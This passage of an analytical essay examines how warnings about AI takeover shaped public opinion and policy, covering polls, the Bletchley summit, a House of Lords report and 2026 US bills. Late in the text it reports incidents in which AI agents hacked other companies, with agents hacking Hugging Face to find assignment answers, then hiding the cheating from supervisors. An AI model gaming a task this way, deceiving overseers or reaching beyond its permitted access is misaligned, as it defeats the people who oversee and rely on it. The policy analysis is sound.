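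Conservative concern fell by only one point in three years. This gives little support to the explanation that matters most for takeover stories, which is that lurid warnings put conservatives off. The warnings could still have alienated some conservatives and persuaded others, leaving the average about the same, but the figures can be explained without a backlash.

The timing is also uncertain because YouGov compared only two dates. Some of the divide seems to have existed before Coxon spoke. In an earlier YouGov survey, 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. But Clearer Thinking, which publishes research and tools for better decision-making, found that political alignment had no significant effect on Americans' overall concern about AI. The data are from October 2025, according to Travis M.,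 who wrote the study's technical report. The measure combined 16 worries, including the suffering of AI systems, so it could have missed a partisan gap in concern about extinction alone.

### How deep the worry goes

It is easy to tell a pollster that humanity may be doomed. In an earlier survey about nine possible causes of extinction, YouGov found that 44 per cent of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 62 per cent said the same of an act of God and 25 per cent of an alien invasion. Some of these people no doubt meant it, but others were probably just agreeing that terrible things can happen.

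Voters' priorities suggest that the worry was shallow, at least before September. In The Argument's poll, 27 per cent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. Jain reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2 per cent who did both. Voters who expected extinction were therefore only slightly more likely than others to make AI a priority, at roughly one in 14 compared with about one in 18.

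Limiting people to two issues is a severe test, because AI risk has to compete with immediate concerns such as rent and medical bills. Some of those voters may also have thought that no politician could do anything about AI, so they might have been frightened and still voted on other issues. Research on fear appeals would predict that response from people who see a threat but no useful action. Still, these results would give a lawmaker little reason to fear losing an election over extinction risk.

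Polls also rarely test whether worried people understand the danger. The Future of Life Institute (2025) tried to, and found that just under half of the American adults it surveyed accurately judged whether AI can deceive people. Fewer accurately judged whether it can act to avoid being shut down. The argument for loss of control depends on these abilities. The institute campaigns on AI risk and decided which answers counted as accurate, so the exact scores deserve some caution. But it had no obvious interest in finding the public badly informed about the evidence for its cause, except perhaps to show that more education was needed.

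However, the fear doesn't seem to come from ignorance. In the survey from late 2024, 49 per cent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36 per cent of all respondents. In YouGov's survey of extinction threats, 63 per cent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them. Worried people may read more about AI, and people can overrate their own knowledge. But if concern came mainly from films and experience dispelled it, frequent users should have been less concerned than people who never used the tools.

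### Whether the concern lasted

A month after the resignation, most Americans were still uneasy. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 per cent held that view in an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October. The question was about speed, though, and some respondents might have been worried about their jobs or their children's schoolwork rather than an AI takeover.

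Earlier alarms give some reason to expect that fear of extinction will fade. YouGov polled people in April 2023, less than two weeks after the Future of Life Institute called for a pause, and the one-sentence statement on extinction followed in May. By the end of 2024, concern about AI ending the human race had fallen by ten points. People who watched *The Day After* also thought less about nuclear war within several weeks. But events gave more support to the warnings of 2026, and further incidents could keep the subject in the news. Quinnipiac could measure how much of September's concern has lasted by repeating its question about human survival word for word.

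## How lawmakers and officials have responded

Few voters rank AI among their main concerns, so lawmakers have been fairly free to decide how seriously to take warnings about it. After the warnings of 2023, Britain held an international summit and set up an institute to test AI models, but no government imposed the pause the Future of Life Institute had requested. The American officials who later complained of "fear-mongering" belonged to an administration that already opposed regulation. In 2026 two members of Congress proposed a ban on superintelligence that might cover AI systems people already use. Dramatic warnings seem to have helped put AI on official agendas, and there is little sign that they made officials less willing to consider its risks, but they have not reliably led to well-targeted rules.

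### From open letter to summit

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. The companies kept training, and governments did not impose a moratorium. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI. It proposed no particular policy, which made it much easier for a government to endorse.

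In early June the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that his country would host the first global summit on AI safety. In a speech the week before it opened, he quoted the extinction statement and said that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He added that this was unlikely and that people did not need to lose sleep over it.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that mentioned possible "catastrophic" harm and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The second phrase is a dry but accurate description of how people could lose control of AI. Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a £100 million taskforce. The government had announced the taskforce in April, partly to help Britain build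 and adopt AI.

Sunak's use of the statement and the taskforce's change of purpose are decent evidence that the warnings influenced British policy. Britain might have acted without the warnings, though, because ChatGPT had made AI a pressing subject for governments and Sunak wanted Britain to lead the world in regulating it.

European Union officials also heard the warnings. Bareis and colleagues, who think such warnings harm regulation, point out that in 2024 the European Commission chose Yoshua Bengio to chair one of the groups drafting a code of practice for general-purpose AI. The finished code lists loss of control among four severe risks that companies should assess. The code supplements the EU's AI Act, much of which deals with present uses of AI in areas such as hiring and policing, so neither the appointment nor the list of risks shows that Europe neglected present harms.

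People disagree about what the failure of California's SB 1047 shows. Bareis and colleagues say that the Center for AI Safety helped draft the bill and that its supporters framed it in alarmist terms. Nate Soares thought the problem was that its supporters had been too timid to mention extinction. Governor Gavin Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing the bill support neither view. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that makes large AI developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model evading its developer's control.

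### What the House of Lords found

A committee of the House of Lords, Britain's upper house, heard 41 expert witnesses and concluded in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) that the government had "pivoted too far" towards high-stakes safety. It said concerns about existential risk "are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities".

Critics of takeover warnings can fairly quote that sentence, but the committee did not dismiss the whole subject. It accurately described loss of control as something that might happen because people gradually hand decisions to systems they don't understand, or because a system pursues goals that conflict with human welfare. It also took seriously lesser disasters that would kill more than 1,000 people in Britain or cost tens of billions of pounds. The committee thought such a disaster unlikely within three years but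 could not rule it out, and it was troubled that there were no agreed warning signs. It called relying on companies' voluntary promises "naïve" and wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models, which many people who fear a takeover also want.

The committee disagreed with the people giving warnings mostly about probability and timing. It thought it "highly likely" that no existential disaster would happen within a decade, but gave no figure. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" to mean roughly 80 to 90 per cent. If the committee meant the same, it left a 10 to 20 per cent chance of such a disaster within ten years, about what Evan Hubinger estimated in 2026. The committee also called existential risk a "remote chance", which means 5 per cent or less on the analysts' scale and fits the rest of its report better. But 5 per cent is also the median that AI experts gave in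 the survey of late 2023. The peers may have been closer to those experts than the word "exaggerated" suggests, and giving figures would have made this clear.

One of the witnesses, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that language models still could not make and carry out long-term plans, which they would need to do to overcome human resistance. He could not say with any certainty that researchers would take more than 20 years to solve this problem. His testimony gave the committee good reason to doubt that disaster was close, but much less reason for its hope that concern would decline as understanding grew.

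The committee also heard that existential risk was a distraction. The evidence it cites for this includes a submission from Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm. Here an investor in AI companies was arguing against talk of extinction, which critics often say serves the AI industry. The firm's interest doesn't make its argument wrong, and the committee warned that organisations might gain from either emphasising or playing down the risks.

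### Vance, Sacks and "fear-mongering"

At the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, the new American vice president, J.D. Vance, told world leaders that he had not come to talk about AI safety. "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity," he said, according to The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. The Washington Times (2025) quotes him as saying, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He said it would be won by building power plants and chip factories.

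Vance's main target in the speech was regulation. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) reports his warning that too many rules could cripple a growing industry. The R Street Institute, a sympathetic think tank, described the speech in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* as a rejection of European-style rules based on precaution.

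In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, also quotes his charge that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Sacks was responding to "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading.

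Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). The investor Reid Hoffman also defended the company, and Dario Amodei publicly rejected the accusation (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

Clark's essay is probably the best candidate for a vivid warning that provoked an official. In it, Clark compares AI to a shape that a child sees in a dark bedroom, and says that people find "a real and mysterious creature" when they turn on the light. But the essay can't have caused Sacks's hostility to Anthropic, because his frustration with the company had been building for months, according to Lee's *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (2025). Newsom had also signed SB 53, which Anthropic supported,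 two weeks before Sacks complained about state regulation.

The administration's position was even older. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal President Biden's order on AI, which it said hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. That month Vance, then a senator, also questioned the motives of large technology companies that asked Congress for safety rules. Neither objection depended on films or lurid stories. Such stories probably gave officials a convenient label for warnings they would have resisted anyway. The stories could still have done harm by making that resistance easier to defend, although most Republican voters in the September 2026 polls put safety before innovation.

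An official who favoured safety rules but turned against them after hearing an overblown warning would be one clear sign that exaggeration had reduced support for those rules. Vance's history doesn't fit that pattern. Three months after the Paris speech, he told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that he had read "AI 2027". When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of hand, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. The scenario got his attention but didn't change the policy, and he was less worried about its plausibility than about China.

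Britain also changed its language, renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit. Ministers said it would focus on the most serious risks and no longer work on bias. Officials who had come to see catastrophe as science fiction would more likely have dropped the catastrophic risks and kept the work on bias. The decision gives some support to critics who worry that present harms get too little attention, though the government may simply have dropped bias because the Trump administration disliked the subject.

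### The bills of 2026

Lawmakers were still drawing on the 2023 pause letter three years later, although it had failed to win a pause. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would stop the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. A draft from his office quotes the letter at length (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). The announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, also cites warnings from inside the industry, including Elon Musk's remark that he had "a lot of AI nightmares".

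A moratorium on new data centres is a blunt response to the risk of losing control of AI. It would slow the growth of computing power, but companies could keep training models in existing ones. It would also treat developers the same whether or not their systems always shut down when ordered to.

On 3 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a more direct measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic five days later, so his warning cannot have prompted it. The sponsors relied mainly on real incidents. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they say that AI systems at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all escaped human control and hacked other companies, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what more than 1,000 of its AI agents had done.

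The sponsors then quote messages that the agents sent one another, such as "We should obey collective" and "Sacrifice rational." The messages are evidence, but on their own they make the episode sound like a robot uprising. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) supplies the missing motive, reporting that the agents hacked Hugging Face to find the answers to an assignment. They tried to hide their cheating even though they acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules. Cheating on a test is less dramatic than a revolt, but it illustrates the argument for loss of control much better, because that argument is about a system seeking the reward for a task by means its makers did not want.

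When Sanders introduced the bill on 23 September, he said, "Scientists have been clear: AI is an existential threat to humanity." Many scientists think so, but others disagree, so he spoke with more certainty than the evidence allowed.

The bill's definitions are a bigger problem. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban any system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity". The word "match" makes the first definition very broad. A system that equaled an average office worker at many tasks would arguably count as a superintelligence, even if it couldn't outwit the people in charge of it.

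The bill would also ban systems with any one of six "precursor" traits, which it defines as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the sponsors have said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If they are right, the bill would outlaw systems that companies already use. Another trait is the ability to deceive humans, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Read literally, that could cover a program that bluffs at poker.

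*Reason* is a libertarian magazine that tends to oppose new regulation, but anyone can check this objection against the bill's wording. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. The sponsors may well want to ban some existing models, since they also want to pause advanced development. If so, they should name those models in the bill, especially since violators could face up to 20 years in prison and, according to *Reason*, the penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A ban on possessing systems with these traits could also stop safety researchers from studying deception, unless regulators exempted them.

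Despite these faults, the list of traits describes the danger more accurately than most films do, and it leaves out consciousness, hatred and robot bodies. A system that escaped control would probably need to deceive people, hack computers or improve itself. The sponsors also want a new federal department to remove the ability to subvert shutdown commands. The bill's weakness is that it treats any system with such an ability as dangerous, regardless of how strong the ability is or whether the developer can reliably stop the system.

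The bill divided people who were worried about AI. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including a Google DeepMind engineer who thought existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which had failed to agree even on milder rules.

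In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (RSI), or AI that designs better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it. He had posted "Ban RSI" a day after METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. METR attributed the faster improvement mostly to the company's use of AI in its own research. A narrower bill could build on measurements like this, but Casar would still have to define RSI, which the September bill mentions once and never defines.

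### Trump, Xi and the race

Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington the week Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. Sanders urged Trump to discuss a ban on superintelligence with Xi, while Representative Ro Khanna called for an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards. Trump had told the United Nations the day before that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said he preferred "superintelligence" because "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

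Trump did not doubt that superintelligence was possible or powerful. He said that whoever wins it "wins", and that America was well ahead of China. Campaigners therefore cannot rely on frightening accounts of AI's power to make leaders cautious. A president can believe everything they say about the power of superintelligence and decide to race for it, just as some Americans responded to the atomic scientists' warnings by wanting more bombs.

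| Measure or position | How well it fits the risk of losing control |
|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Identifies the cause correctly but requires nothing of companies |
| California's SB 53 | Covers models that evade control, but lets developers write their own safety plans |
| Data-centre moratorium | Slows the supply of computing power without checking how any system behaves |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Targets relevant abilities, but in terms broad enough to cover much less dangerous systems |
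| Inspections and standards agreed with China | Could reduce the pressure to race, if inspectors could detect violations |
| Trump's race for superintelligence | Assumes that the winner will stay in control |

The better-targeted measures in the table deal with things officials can check, as the computer security directive that followed *WarGames* did. A rule requiring developers to show they can shut down their systems would be similarly practical. Most Americans already want companies to meet independent safety standards.

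### What local officials thought

Speeches and bills come from a few prominent politicians, but Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed elected officials from American counties, towns and cities for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. They received 524 responses in spring 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and 504 in May and June 2023, after it had.

| Local officials' views | 2022 | 2023 |
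|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats who agreed | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans who agreed | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

Support for regulation rose 18 points between the two years. With samples of this size, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about six points for the whole group, so the rise is almost certainly real. Republican support rose most, by 25 points, and the gap between the parties halved, from 32 points to 16. The spring of 2023 was also when newspapers were full of alarm about AI. If that alarm had made regulation look silly to conservatives, Republican support would probably not have risen so much.

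But the survey can't show that warnings of takeover caused the rise. Hatz and colleagues think ChatGPT is a likely explanation but acknowledge they can't rule out others. The risks officials most often expected by 2050 were also much more ordinary, with 83 per cent expecting more surveillance and 69 per cent expecting more misinformation. An official with those worries could want regulation without having thought about losing control of AI.

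Fifty-two per cent of the officials said they did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 30 per cent said they did. ControlAI similarly reported that most of the lawmakers it met had never had extinction risk explained to them. Officials who know little about a subject may be easier to alarm, but they are also less able to notice when a bill's definitions are too broad.

The Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement on 30 May 2023, while the second survey was under way. If the researchers kept the date of each response, they could compare officials who answered in the week before the statement with those who answered in the week after. Both groups had already heard of ChatGPT, so its release is unlikely to explain a difference between them. A jump in pessimism or in support for regulation would be modest evidence that the statement had an effect, though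 the groups might be small and people who answer late may differ from those who answer early.

### Did the warnings open doors or close them?

The evidence suggests that vivid warnings put AI on the political agenda. A British prime minister quoted one before a summit, a senator copied another into a bill, and the vice president read a third. Officials who dismissed such warnings usually gave reasons other than sensationalism, such as competition with China, the cost of regulation or the motives of AI companies. A House of Lords committee called existential fears exaggerated but still asked for mandatory tests.

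This evidence is biased towards visible successes. A legislator who finds the subject absurd may decline a meeting or decide not to give a speech, and such decisions are rarely recorded. Members of Congress who praised Yudkowsky and Soares's book in private but would not do so publicly may have believed its argument but feared ridicule. A politician who thinks AI takeover sounds like a film might instead cite China to reporters because it is a more respectable objection.

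Researchers could look for such hidden damage by recording each lawmaker's position on technology regulation before 2023, then following later votes and speeches. If ridicule made lawmakers less willing to consider AI risk, some who had supported strict rules for other technologies should resist rules for AI and mention science fiction or false alarms. If nearly all the mockery comes from people who opposed regulation all along, the lurid stories probably did little more than give them a label to use.

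An experiment would give a clearer answer. Groups that brief lawmakers could randomly assign each lawmaker either a plain explanation of loss of control or the same explanation with a dramatised scenario. They would then record who agreed to a second meeting, who signed a public statement and who could explain the danger correctly a month later. About half of the British lawmakers whom ControlAI briefed signed its statement. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in that share from 50 to 40 per cent, researchers would need about 390 lawmakers for each version of the briefing. The total of 780 is more than the 650 members of the House of Commons, but the United States has over 7,000 state legislators, and many of them will soon have to vote on AI bills.
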